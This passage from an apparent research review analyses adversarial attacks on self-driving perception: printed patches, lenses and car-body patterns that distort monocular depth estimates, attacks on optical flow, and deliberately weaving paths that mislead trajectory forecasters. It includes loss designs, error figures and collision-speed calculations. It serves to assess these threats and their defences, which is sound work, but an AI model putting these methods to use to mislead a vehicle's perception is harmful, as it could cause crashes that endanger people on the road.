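*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* describes the first attack on monocular depth estimation in real scenes, using printed patches designed to change the estimated depth only around themselves. Cheng and colleagues instead try to increase the estimated distance to the whole vehicle by minimising the average of (1/depth)² over all its pixels. Their optimiser also moves the edges of the patch to find the most sensitive part of the car, and another loss term makes the pattern look like dirt or rust.

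In digital tests, researchers pasted a car into 100 KITTI scenes at a distance of 7 m. A patch covering a ninth of the car's rear caused a mean error of 16.8 m on the network Monodepth2, 15.2 m on DepthHints and 6.3 m on Manydepth, so the car appeared to be roughly 13 to 24 m away. The error depended heavily on the patch's position. On Monodepth2, patches of the same size in nine fixed places caused errors of 3 to 15 m.

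Using 7 m makes the attack look stronger than it would be at the distance where the car has to start braking. Cheng and colleagues took 7 m as the braking distance from 25 mph, which implies a deceleration of almost 9 m/s². At 6 m/s², the car would need 10 m to stop. In a separate test at distances from 7 to 35 m, the error in estimated distance always exceeded 3 m but was largest at close range.

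Later researchers changed the loss to extend the effect beyond the patch. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, squared the remaining depth difference for pixels under the patch but not for the rest of the object. Once the difference x is below 0.5 in the network's units, the slope of x² is less than 1, so the optimiser gives more weight to the pixels outside the patch. Their patch caused a mean depth error of more than 14 m and affected up to 99% of the target region.

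*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an exponential loss for the uncovered pixels, which has a steeper slope than the square at every value. The patch covered a ninth of the target car and caused an average error of 18 m. The loss contributed more to the error than the patch's shape did. In one comparison, a plain rectangle with the new loss caused an error of 16.5 m, and optimising its shape and position raised this to 19.2 m. With only the part of the loss that covers the patch area, the error was 7.3 m. The researchers claim an average error of more than 7 m across their digital and physical experiments, so 18 m is not a reliable estimate of the effect of a printed patch on a road.

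Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole car with a repeating pattern so the attack would work from any side. In images from the CARLA simulator, taken 3 to 15 m from the car, Monodepth2's distance estimates were off by 12.8 m on average. The error exceeded 20 m at viewing angles of 60–120° and 230–300°, presumably the car's sides. If the camera angles were evenly spread, the average error at all other angles must have been below about 9 m. The camera of a car following in the same lane faces the rear of the car ahead, so the 12.8 m average probably overstates the effect there. The attack also weakened beyond 9 m, but a car at 30 mph has to start braking at 15 m.

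For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed the pattern on a 1:24 model car and photographed it with a phone. The error in estimated distance was 10 to 11 m at the scale of a full-size car, since a model 40 cm from the lens looks as large as a real car 9.6 m away. The test therefore covers printing and lighting but not the view from a moving vehicle.

Comparisons between these attacks are unreliable. The patch by Cheng and colleagues caused a distance error of 16.8 m in their own test, 7.2 m in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, and 5.6 m when Zheng and colleagues spread the pattern over a whole car, which its designers did not intend.

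### When the 3D detector loses the car

Some software converts the depth map into a cloud of 3D points, called pseudo-lidar, and searches it for objects. A patch can distort the cloud so badly that it no longer resembles a car. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a 3D detector called PointPillars. The detector found the unaltered car in all 100 digital scenes but missed the car with a small patch in 93% to 98% of them, depending on the depth network. When the patch covered a third of the car's rear, the detector missed the car in every scene.

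They also filmed a real car on three routes, with and without the patch, and analysed five frames a second. The patch raised the mean depth error from 0.6 to 7.8 m. PointPillars detected the unaltered car in 1,171 of 1,291 frames (90.7%) and the patched car in 66 of 1,278 (5.2%).

For a stack that relies on pseudo-lidar alone, this is in effect a very strong hiding attack. If detections were independent, the chance of four detections in a row (H = 4) would be about 7 in a million, though clustering probably makes it higher. If the stack also has an ordinary image detector, the tracker may keep the other car on its list but at the wrong distance. Cheng and colleagues expect the approaching vehicle to continue until it crashes, but they did not connect the detector to a tracker or planner.

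### How hard would the car hit?

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15 m to stop. If every distance it estimates is 1.5 times too long, it will think it is 15 m away when it is only 10 m away. Braking from there leaves an impact speed of

√(13.4² − 2 · 6 · 10) = 7.7 m/s, or about 17 mph

For a car that brakes at the last possible moment, the general result is

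impact speed = v · √(1 − 1/k)

where v is the initial speed and k is the estimated distance divided by the true one. The share of speed left at impact does not depend on the brakes or the initial speed. Small errors matter more than one might expect: an estimate only 10% too long leaves 30% of the speed.

A more careful planner would start braking gently at 3.4 m/s², keep recalculating the required deceleration, and brake harder as needed, up to 6 m/s². The table compares the two planners, assuming that the car's speed measurement is correct and that the planner aims to stop exactly at the obstacle. In the last two columns, the distance estimate becomes correct once the car is 12 m from the obstacle.

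| Estimated ÷ true distance | Last-moment braking | Early braking | Last-moment, correct from 12 m | Early, correct from 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 5.5 m/s | stops |
| 1.5 | 7.7 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 6.0 m/s | stops |
| 2 | 9.5 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| 3 | 10.9 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s |

The early planner still crashes when the error persists, because the estimated distance is always longer than the true distance. If it planned to stop 3 m behind the obstacle as a safety margin, it would avoid the collision at k = 1.5, but by only about 40 cm.

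If the error disappears while the car is still at least 15 m away, both planners can stop the car. At k = 1.5, the last-moment planner is vulnerable only between 15 and 10 m, which the car covers in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second. After that, it is already braking as hard as it can, so correcting the estimate has no effect. As with stop signs, the average error over the whole approach is a poor guide to whether the car stops, unless the error covers this stretch.

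Printed patches don't lengthen every distance by the same factor. If the estimate is instead too long by a fixed amount, the car stops that far beyond the point it was aiming for, so a planner that leaves a 3 m gap can tolerate an error of up to 3 m. If the error were 7.8 m, the average in the road test, a planner that leaves the same gap and brakes at the last moment would hit the stopped car at about 7.6 m/s. This speed is only a rough guide because the error may differ from the average at the distance where braking begins.

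### The wrong distance also gives a wrong speed

A tracker that gets its distances from the depth network will also misjudge how fast the gap is closing, and this can help or hurt the attacker. If every estimated distance is 1.5 times the true one, a gap that is closing at 13.4 m/s seems to close at 20.1 m/s. The stopped car then appears to be driving towards the self-driving car at 6.7 m/s, which is a reason to brake sooner. The time to collision, distance divided by closing speed, is still correct because both numbers are wrong by the same factor. A car that brakes according to time to collision could therefore resist this kind of error.

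An error that grows during the approach is worse. Suppose it rises from 3 m when the stopped car is 35 m away to 10 m when the stopped car is 7 m away. The self-driving car covers 28 m, but the estimated distance falls by only 21 m, from 38 to 17 m. The stopped car therefore appears both farther away than it is and to be driving away at a quarter of the self-driving car's speed. Both errors can make the planner brake later. Cheng and colleagues' patch caused larger errors at close range, which suggests that its error would grow during an approach.

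An attacker can also make objects seem too close, though patches have had a smaller effect in this direction. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a car's average estimated depth fell from 6.8 to 5.1 m. For a car straight ahead, this would mainly cause early braking. But a depth error shifts an object's estimated position along the camera's line of sight, so an object off to one side also appears at the wrong sideways position. If the near side of a parked car is 2.1 m from the middle of the lane and its distance is estimated at half the true value, that side appears only 1.05 m from the middle. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the parked car would seem to stick out into traffic.

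Comparing an object's estimated distance with its size in the image could expose large errors. If a car 1.8 m wide is estimated to be at 3.4 times its true distance, it would have to be 6.1 m wide to fill the same pixels. At 1.5 times, it would have to be 2.7 m wide, which is close enough to a lorry's width that the error might pass the check. Simpler defences did poorly in tests by Cheng and colleagues, who tried five image alterations. As with tracker hijacking, only median blur helped much, and it also made the depth estimates for unaltered cars considerably worse.

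### A lens on the camera, and a simulated crash

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, simulated how a depth error affects a car's braking. Their attacker fixes a small lens a few centimetres in front of the car's camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, while a convex lens can make them look closer. The attacker needs no knowledge of the depth-estimation network but must have access to the parked car.

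The physical results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Its average "error rate" of 11.48% for concave lenses is the difference between the measured depth and the depth the attacker aimed for. A low value means the result was close to the prediction, and the predicted shift was often small. The table compares the estimates from the researchers' test vehicle with and without a concave lens, averaged over nine combinations of lens strength and position.

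| True distance | Estimate without lens | Average with lens | Range with lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 6.5 m | 6.0 m | 5.1–7.7 m |
| 9 m | 8.6 m | 9.4 m | 8.7–10.9 m |
| 12 m | 11.7 m | 12.0 m | 10.6–13.1 m |

At 6 m, eight of the nine combinations made the object seem closer, the opposite of the intended effect. The largest increase in estimated distance was 27%, at 9 m. With a phone camera, the increase reached 37%. The lens has to sit close to the camera to be inconspicuous, and Zhou and colleagues give 5 cm as an example. With a 4 cm gap, the test vehicle's average estimates were 6.2, 9.1 and 11.7 m, so at 12 m the lens made almost no difference. Convex lenses sometimes blurred the image so much that the detector YOLOv8 missed the car, which could be more dangerous than a modest error in distance.

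The researchers tested the attack on a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA. Without the attack, the car stopped behind a fire truck, but under attack it began to brake too late and crashed into the truck. However, CARLA supplied the true depth map in place of a depth network's estimate, and the researchers changed the values in the area covered by a simulated lens before passing the map to the driving software. They don't report speeds, the number of runs or a crash rate.

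The simulation shows that a car can crash if its software receives an overestimated distance, which already follows from the braking calculation. It does not show that a real lens would cause a large enough error. Testing this would require the simulated car to drive using a depth network's estimates from the altered camera images.

### Stereo cameras and more robust networks

Two cameras side by side provide a physical measure of distance that a single image lacks. If they are a distance B apart, an object's position differs between their images by

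disparity = f · B / D

pixels. With f = 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, the disparity is 33 pixels for a car 15 m away and 22 pixels for one 22.5 m away. To make the nearer car look 1.5 times as far away, an attacker has to create a mismatch of 11 pixels. A pattern printed on the car doesn't do this by itself, because both cameras see it at its true position, so the attacker has to mislead the software that matches the two images. At longer distances a smaller mismatch is enough. At 50 m, an error of 5 pixels doubles the estimate. Light offers another route: Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack that made a stereo system perceive a non-existent obstacle by shining light from two sources.

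The training method seems to matter a lot for single-camera networks. Zheng and colleagues tested their full-body pattern on four of them, and the mean error was 12.8 m on Monodepth2 (2019), 10.3 m on DepthHints (2019), 6.8 m on Manydepth (2021) and 2.2 m on RobustDepth (2023). The researchers attribute RobustDepth's result to its training on images altered to simulate bad weather. Manydepth can compare successive frames, which may also help, since a printed pattern doesn't change how an object's image shifts and grows as the camera moves.

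A 3 m stopping gap is enough to cover an error of 2.2 m, if the error stays that small during braking. But 2.2 m is an average over many angles and distances, and an attacker who knew about the weather training might find a stronger pattern. Four networks are too few to show that newer models are generally safer, and the comparison does not include the large general-purpose depth models that have appeared since.

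## Can attacks on optical flow affect driving?

An attack on optical flow could in principle mislead a car about how fast it is approaching an obstacle, but studies of these attacks have measured only the error in the flow estimate, in pixels. Researchers have made networks estimate motion in the wrong direction or no motion at all, and none of them connected the attacked network to a tracker, a collision warning or a vehicle's controls.

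### Motion from two images

Optical flow gives every pixel a displacement (u, v), which is how far it moves horizontally and vertically from one image to the next. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists object tracking and visual odometry among the uses of optical flow. Visual odometry estimates a camera's own movement from its images, which helps a robot or vehicle work out where it is. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) cites two research systems for automated driving that use flow, one of them for prediction and planning. But a modular stack can work without optical flow, since a tracker like SORT estimates velocities from bounding boxes.

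Flow could also support a collision warning, because an object grows in the image as the camera approaches it. Take a point r pixels from the spot the camera is heading towards. If the point moves outwards by Δr pixels between two images and the closing speed is constant, then

time to collision = r / Δr frames

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph towards a stopped car that is 1.8 m wide and 15 m ahead. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, each side of the stopped car is 60 pixels from the centre of the image. At 20 frames a second, each side moves outwards by 2.8 pixels before the next frame. Dividing 60 by 2.8 gives the time to collision, about 21 frames or 1.07 seconds, without an estimate of distance.

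Many flow networks find these displacements by first turning each small region of both images into a list of numerical features. A correlation layer then compares the features at each location in the first image with those at possible destinations in the second and scores their similarity. A high score suggests a match, and later layers convert the scores into a flow estimate.

The usual measure of mistakes is the end-point error (EPE), the distance between the estimated and true displacements, averaged over N pixels:

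EPE = (1/N) · Σ √((u − u*)² + (v − v*)²)

Here u* and v* are the true values. If a pixel moves 3 pixels to the right and the network predicts 1 pixel to the left, the error at that pixel is 4.

### A patch that reverses the flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, were the first to attack flow networks with a patch. They optimised a circular pattern to minimise the cosine of the angle between the original and attacked flow vectors, which pushes the network towards outputting flow in the opposite direction. The optimisation averaged over random positions, small rotations and small changes of size. They treated the network's output on images without the patch as the correct flow, so they could use about 32,000 unlabelled driving images instead of the 200 with measured flow.

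The patch stayed in the same place in both images, like a sticker on the windscreen, so its true flow was zero. The table gives the average end-point error in pixels on the KITTI driving dataset, with the patch's share of the image in brackets.

| Network | No patch | 25 pixels wide (0.1%) | 51 pixels (0.5%) | 102 pixels (2.1%) | 153 pixels (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.6 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 82.4 | 95.3 |
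| FlowNet2 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 59.6 |
| SpyNet | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| PWC-Net | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Back2Future | 17.5 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 |

FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoder networks, which compress the images into a coarse summary and expand it into a flow map. The other three are spatial pyramids, which estimate flow on a small version of the image and refine it at higher resolutions. A patch covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb the encoder-decoders' flow estimates in up to half of the image.

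In a more realistic test, Ranjan and colleagues made the patch move as if it were fixed to a stationary object in the scene. They optimised one pattern on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, then tried it on other methods. FlowNetC's error rose from 14.6 to 86.1 pixels, although they had not optimised the pattern on that network. The error was still 80.7 pixels when they left out the area under the patch. The errors of the pyramid networks and of two older methods without neural networks hardly changed. A printed copy of the pattern also disrupted both encoder-decoder networks when the researchers filmed it, but they give no error figures for the printed version.

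Part of the damage came from a mistake in the test. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input colours differently from the way the two encoder-decoders, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, required. With the largest patch at the most damaging position in each image, FlowNet2's error was 43.1 pixels with the original scaling and 13.4 with the correct scaling, compared with 10.1 without a patch. FlowNetC's error fell from 197 to 52 pixels, still far above its 11.5 without a patch. So of the five networks, only FlowNetC, which dates from 2015, was severely vulnerable.

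### The aperture problem

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the encoder-decoder design caused the vulnerability. Schrodi and colleagues ruled this out with FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder that is almost the same as FlowNetC but has no correlation layer. A patch 102 pixels wide, placed in the worst position, raised FlowNetS's error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels.

To find which part of FlowNetC caused the failure, they then ran the network on an attacked image but replaced one part's output with its output for a patch of harmless random noise. Replacing the output of the correlation layer cut the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels. Replacing the output of a connection that bypasses this layer didn't reduce the error.

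The correlation layer fails because of the aperture problem, the difficulty of estimating motion through a small window. If the window shows only vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, a shift of 0, 8 or 16 pixels produces the same picture, so the layer gives high scores to several displacements. A wider window also includes the edge of the pattern or the road around it, so only the true displacement matches everything in view.

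Each feature that FlowNetC compares depends on a window of 31 by 31 pixels, which fits inside a patch 102 pixels wide. The windows are 106 pixels wide in RAFT, a more accurate network from 2020, and 631 pixels wide in PWC-Net. RAFT also combines comparisons over larger areas, which further reduces the ambiguity.

If this explanation is right, an attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of fine black and white stripes by hand. In the worst position, it raised FlowNetC's error from 11.5 to 46.1 pixels. A version 25 pixels wide, narrower than the network's window, raised the error only to 16.7 pixels.

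The researchers also tested the explanation by modifying both networks. They deepened FlowNetC's early layers until the window was 103 pixels wide and trained the network with RAFT's more modern procedure. The hand-drawn disc raised the error of this Robust FlowNetC from 10.0 to 13.1 pixels. When they gave RAFT FlowNetC's early layers and removed another component that supplies context, its worst-case error with the disc rose from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels. The first result is harder to attribute to the window alone because the training also changed, but the second supports the explanation.

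### Defences that damage ordinary images

Later tests confirm that newer networks resist patches. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a patch 100 pixels wide shifted the estimated flow outside its own area. The average shift was 73.7 pixels for FlowNetC, but only 0.33 for RAFT, 0.56 for GMA and 0.57 for FlowFormer. GMA and FlowFormer are later networks that build on RAFT's design. They correctly estimate that the patch isn't moving, so the error doesn't spread.

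Scheurer and colleagues also tested two defences that try to find and remove a patch. Both search for blocks of the image with unusually strong changes in brightness. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) darkens the suspicious pixels, while inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP) fills them in from their surroundings.

On FlowNetC, LGS cut the shift from 73.7 pixels to 3.8, and ILP cut it to 4.7. But an attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a smoother patch that is harder to detect. Such patches caused shifts of 23.4 pixels with LGS and 55.3 with ILP.

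For the better networks, the defences did more harm than the patches. On images without a patch, RAFT's end-point error rose from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels with LGS and 1.36 with ILP, because both defences also erase sharp details of ordinary objects. With a standard patch in view, either defence increased the shift in RAFT's flow from 0.33 to about 1.4 pixels.

This second result is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems. The defences compare each block with the strongest contrast in the image, so a high-contrast patch can make them erase less of the rest of the scene. The flow elsewhere then changes because it becomes more accurate, but the measure counts any change as a loss of robustness. The loss of accuracy on normal images is the clearer reason not to use these defences.

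### Edited images and optimised snow

A network that resists patches can still fail badly against an attacker who can change every pixel. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn developed the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) to measure this worst case. It assumes the attacker has white-box access and can edit both images. The attack limits the average change per pixel to a chosen share of the colour range and, within that limit, brings the estimated flow as close as possible to a target, usually zero everywhere.

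With changes to the images limited to 0.5%, PCFA reduced RAFT's average estimated motion on KITTI from about 32 pixels to 3.5. Of the five networks in the study, RAFT and GMA were the most accurate but among the easiest to disturb. SpyNet was the least accurate and the most robust.

To attack a moving car, the attacker would have to read each new pair of images, compute a change and insert it before the flow network runs, all within 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second. A single change prepared in advance for all images is easier to use but much weaker. It left RAFT's average estimated motion at 28.5 pixels. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that well-designed flow networks are robust if the attacker cannot access the image stream.

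Weather changes the ranking again. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) added 3,000 simulated snowflakes to each scene. The flakes had 3D positions, disappeared behind objects and moved consistently between the two images. The optimiser then adjusted their positions, colours and transparency to push the estimated flow towards zero. The result looked like ordinary snow to a human observer.

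The table gives the average shift in estimated flow, in pixels. The patch results come from Scheurer and colleagues' tests on KITTI, and the others come from scenes in the animated film *Sintel*, so only the last three columns are directly comparable with each other.

| Network | Patch | PCFA | Random snow | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.8 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| SpyNet | 1.5 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
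| RAFT | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| GMA | 0.6 | 12.8 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| FlowFormer | 0.6 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

FlowFormer was the most vulnerable to PCFA and the least vulnerable to snow. The wider window that protects Robust FlowNetC from patches did not help it against either attack. The networks differ partly because the less accurate ones spread a snowflake's motion over a large area, while the accurate ones confine it to the flake. Some of the shift in the accurate networks' flow estimates is therefore correct, since the flakes do move.

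An attacker cannot control where snowflakes fall, and the researchers present the attack as a worst-case test rather than a threat. The random snow is more relevant to driving, because it caused about half of RAFT's shift without any attacker. Adding random snow to half of one set of RAFT's training images reduced the shift from optimised snow from 9.9 to 3.8 pixels and slightly improved accuracy on normal images. The training did not reduce the effect of optimised fog, which was small to begin with.

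### The missing link to driving

Recent benchmarks have focused on ordinary image damage, and they too measure only the flow. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) applied 20 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and weather, to rendered video, and all nine flow networks they tested were sensitive to it. Yi and colleagues tested 33 versions of flow networks on damaged KITTI images and other real video. Heavy image compression and droplets on the lens did more harm than fog, and no network was best in every setting. Scheurer and colleagues do mention downstream harm, but to action recognition, in which software labels what people in a video are doing.

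The average error in pixels is a poor measure of how an attack would affect driving. In the earlier example, the sides of the stopped car move outwards by 2.8 pixels per frame. If an attack halved that motion, the estimated time to collision would double from 1.07 to 2.14 seconds, although the error would be only 1.4 pixels on a small part of the image. RAFT's average shift of 0.33 pixels under a patch therefore doesn't guarantee a safe estimate for the car ahead. On the other hand, an error of 50 pixels in the sky might not matter.

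The direction of the error also matters. If both sides of the stopped car seem to move 1.4 pixels further to the left, the error changes neither the car's apparent size nor the time to collision. The car appears to be moving sideways at about 0.4 m/s, a much smaller false velocity than the one in the tracker-hijacking example.

An attack that erases all motion, as PCFA does, would make the stopped car seem to stay the same size, so a warning based on flow alone would not sound. But it would also make the road and buildings appear motionless, as if the self-driving car had stopped. The self-driving car could detect this by checking its wheel-speed sensors. A local error of a pixel or two around the vehicle ahead would pass that check. Radar would be a better safeguard against such an error because it measures closing speed directly.

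## Can another driver mislead the car's forecast of traffic?

An attacker can mislead a self-driving car even if the car measures every position correctly. The car uses each nearby vehicle's recent path to forecast where that vehicle will go, so a driver who weaves slightly can make it predict a lane change or a stop that doesn't happen. On recorded data, such paths have more than doubled the average forecast error. The effect is smaller when researchers allow only paths that a real car could drive, and few studies have tested whether the self-driving car brakes or crashes as a result.

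Unlike in the ADVTRAJ attack on pedestrian tracking, the tracker makes no mistake here, and every history it passes on is true.

### Measuring a wrong forecast

A predictor takes past positions and returns future ones, both at fixed time steps. In Apolloscape, a dataset of urban driving, the predictor receives six positions half a second apart and forecasts the next six. Some predictors return one path per vehicle, and others return several with probabilities.

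The two standard measures are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − s_t‖

FDE = ‖p_T − s_T‖

Here p_t and s_t are the forecast and actual positions at step t, and T is the number of steps. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) also lists the miss rate, the share of forecasts whose final position is off by more than a set distance.

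None of these measures shows the direction of the error. Suppose a car is driving straight at 30 mph in the next lane. If the forecast puts it 2 m too far forward, it seems to arrive only 0.15 seconds early. If the forecast is off by 2 m to the side, the car seems to be changing lanes. Both errors add the same amount to the ADE, but only the second is likely to make the self-driving car brake.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore added four measures. Each averages, over the forecast, the part of the error that points in one direction: left, right, forwards or backwards. They consider an average of 1.85 m, half the width of a lane in their datasets, likely to affect the self-driving car, because the last forecast position is then probably in another lane.

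### How a small swerve becomes a large error

Zhang and colleagues say their attack on trajectory prediction for self-driving cars is the first to consider real-world constraints. The attacker drives near the self-driving car along a path calculated in advance. The researchers calculate this path by shifting each past position in a recorded path by up to 1 m, so a car that started in the middle of its lane stays in it. They also keep speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes each within three standard deviations of its average in the dataset.

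With white-box access, the search starts from random shifts in position. If the shifts exceed a limit, the search scales them all down by the same factor until they are within it. It then adjusts the positions along the gradient of the forecast error, and repeats the scaling and adjustment up to 100 times.

For black-box access, the researchers used particle swarm optimisation, which tries ten candidate paths at a time and adjusts their shifts over up to 100 rounds. This method needs only the predictor's forecasts, but it did about as well as the white-box search. One reason is that a history of six positions has only 12 coordinates to choose, whereas a printed patch has thousands of pixels.

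A small shift can cause a large error because the predictor extends it into the future. Take a crude predictor that assumes a car will repeat its last half-second of movement, and suppose the attacker's latest position is 30 cm to the left of the recorded one. The forecast moves another 30 cm to the left at every step, so after n steps the error is

error = (n + 1) · 0.3 m

That is 2.1 m after 3 seconds and 3.9 m after 6. Neural predictors use more of the history, which makes them more accurate in normal traffic but gives an attacker more positions to exploit.

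### Ten combinations of predictor and dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes contain urban driving, and NGSIM contains highway driving. One predictor, Trajectron++, can also use a map, which only nuScenes supplies. The table gives the ADE for a white-box attack on a single forecast.

| Predictor | Dataset | Normal ADE | Attacked ADE | Increase |
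|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 m | 7.14 m | 262% |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 m | 9.24 m | 27% |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 m | 8.32 m | 52% |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 138% |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 m | 7.05 m | 30% |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 m | 7.83 m | 48% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 443% |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 m | 9.64 m | 317% |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 m | 8.73 m | 64% |
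| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 m | 6.81 m | 153% |

The researchers report average increases of 167% in ADE and 150% in FDE, but in half the combinations the ADE rose by 64% or less. The percentages depend heavily on the predictor's accuracy without an attack. Trajectron++ shows the largest increases because its normal error was very low on two datasets, while the errors under attack all lie between 5.6 and 9.6 m.

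Zhang and colleagues also report that 62.2% of attacks caused an average deviation of more than 1.85 m, half a lane width, and were therefore likely to affect a real car. This probably overstates the danger. The count appears to include deviations along the road, where half a lane width has no special meaning, as well as sideways deviations. Deviations averaged 3.84 m along the road and 2.03 m sideways. Some forecasts were also off by more than 1.85 m without an attack. On NGSIM, GRIP++ placed vehicles an average of 5.3 m too far back in normal driving and 5.85 m under attack.

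The attacker has to compute the path before driving it, without knowing exactly what the surrounding traffic will do, but this barely weakens the attack. When the researchers replaced the other vehicles' real movements with forecasts, the attack kept 95% of its effect. Removing all other vehicles from the scene made no clear difference, so the error in the car's forecast comes almost entirely from the attacker's own path.

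### A lane change that never happens

In the main case study, another car drove beside the self-driving car and shifted its own path by at most 0.5 m over 3 seconds. This raised the average leftward error in GRIP++'s forecasts from 0.18 to 1.27 m. That error is below the 1.85 m threshold, but the forecast path still crossed the self-driving car's path. Under planning rules like those in Apollo's published code, the self-driving car would try to stop before the crossing point, which would require braking at 12 m/s².

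That is twice the deceleration Wang and colleagues modelled as hard braking in their stop-sign tests, and more than most cars can achieve. A real car would therefore brake as hard as it could, and a vehicle close behind might hit it.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced a false lane change against the complete Apollo 6.0 software in the LGSVL simulator, and the Apollo car braked. This shows that the attack can change a planner's decision, but they describe only one scenario and give no success rate.

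An attacker can also hide a real manoeuvre. In another case, the attacker's car was moving into the self-driving car's lane, but the predictor forecast that it would go straight on. The self-driving car would have recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than without the attack. In a third case, a car 10 m ahead varied its speed slightly, and the forecast showed it braking. The forecast placed the car an average of 2.99 m too far back, up from 0.22 m, which was enough to trigger slowing down under the planning rules.

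### Could a car drive these paths?

It is hard to judge whether a car could follow a path given as a few positions far apart in time. If the positions are half a second apart, moving one of them 30 cm sideways implies sideways accelerations of about 1.2 and 2.4 m/s². If they are a tenth of a second apart, the same shift implies 30 and 60 m/s², which no car can reach.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, address this by changing the car's controls instead of its positions. They first reconstruct a dense path that passes through the recorded positions. They then optimise the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which measures how sharply the path bends, using a simple model of how a vehicle moves:

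new speed = v + a · Δt

new heading = θ + v · κ · Δt

The model calculates the new position from the speed and heading. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can trace an error in the forecast back to the controls. The optimisation also penalises getting close to other vehicles, straying from the original path and exceeding the vehicle's physical limits.

The researchers tested AdvDO on 150 nuScenes scenes with two predictors, Trajectron++ and the newer AgentFormer, each with and without a map. The average displacement error (ADE) rose by 70% to 85%. In their summary, they report increases of more than 50% in the standard measures and 37% in planning-aware measures, which give more weight to forecast errors that would change the self-driving car's plan. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of the attack paths and judged an average of 2.2 to break a traffic rule.

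Cao and colleagues also rebuilt the attack by Zhang and colleagues and found that 9% to 14% of its paths bent more sharply than a car can turn. With corrected limits, the attack raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.83 m to only 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m before the correction. AdvDO reached 3.39 m within the limits, so realistic paths can still cause large errors if the attacker searches over the car's control inputs.

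Their criticism of the limits taken from nuScenes seems less fair. They write that these limits are meaningless because accelerations in the dataset exceed 20 m/s². But Zhang and colleagues calculated the limits from the average and spread of the data, which gave a maximum forward acceleration of 2.55 m/s².

### Constraining the future path too

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object that earlier researchers changed the attacker's past path but still compared the forecast with the future path in the original recording. After a swerve, the attacker's car may no longer be able to follow the recorded path. If it has to follow the predicted path instead, the forecast is correct and the attack has failed, even though the measured error is large.

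In the 30 cm example, the attacker's car is moving left at 0.6 m/s when the predictor makes its forecast. It would need a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s² to be back on the recorded path half a second later. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against such jumps by including three recorded positions after the altered stretch in their limit checks.

AdvDO's results suggest that the objection matters. In one version of the attack, the attacker's car had to end its altered history with the same position, heading and speed as in the recording, so that the recorded future was still possible. The ADE then rose by between 15% and 32%, compared with between 70% and 85% without this requirement.

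Schumann and colleagues instead optimise the attacker's past and future controls together and keep both close to the original manoeuvre. They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, in which 16 people turned in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives results for attacks designed to raise the ADE.

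| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions, no physical limits | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, limits from the dataset | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls, past path constrained | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, past and future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The most realistic attack still doubled the forecast error, but only to 25 cm, which would rarely affect the car's planning. The error was small partly because the forecast was short, and errors grow with time.

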